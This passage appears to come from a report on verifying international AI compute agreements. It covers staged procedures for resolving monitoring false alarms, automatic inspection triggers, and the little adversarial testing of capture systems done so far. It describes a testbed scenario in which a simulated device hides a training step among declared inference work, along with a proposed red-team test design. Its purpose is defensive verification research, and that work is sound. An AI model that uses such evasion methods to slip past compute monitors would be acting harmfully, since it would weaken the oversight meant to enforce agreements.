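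The working paper recommends extensive testing to learn what usually causes false alarms, and a procedure in which the host discloses more at each stage until the parties can attribute the problem to an error or to cheating. The verifier might first repeat the check, then compare records from another tap, then examine the device in a laboratory. The verifier would be justified in making a formal accusation only if the failure was still unexplained after this process. The host should have access to the same evidence as the verifier and be able to propose its own tests.

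The parties would also need to decide who can start an investigation. AMC Insights (2026), from Uppsala University, argues that states have historically avoided formal challenge inspections when the suspected violator has a powerful ally. It proposes that unusual computing activity trigger inspections automatically, so no state has to make an accusation. This could also help an honest host, since an automatic visit would be less damaging than a public charge. But an overly sensitive trigger would cause constant disruption. Refusing an inspection could count as a procedural violation, even without proof of a hidden job.

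### What adversarial teams have tested

Nobody appears to have published a test in which an adversarial team tried to defeat a complete capture system. Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested one evasive training method against their alerts, but did not attack the monitoring software. Cankaya and colleagues say specialists in cybersecurity and physical security still need to test their gateway. Baker and colleagues caution that many of the technologies they describe have yet to be built or stress-tested.

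*Fides*, an open-source software testbed, includes some small adversarial tests. In one, a simulated device hides a training step among declared inference work, and the verifier catches it in the third of 15 rounds of checks. The model behind the test predicts a 46% chance of detection in each round and a more than 99.7% chance within ten rounds. The tests use artificial activity records, with no real tap, network or GPU. *Fides* signs its records with Ed25519, which is not a post-quantum algorithm.

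Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes a pilot that will combine network taps with recomputation on a rack of NVIDIA H200 GPUs, which may provide the hardware for a more realistic test. A useful adversarial test would give the attackers their own copy of the equipment and months to study it, because a state would have both. A second team, acting as the verifier, should try to steal the host's data or disrupt its work.
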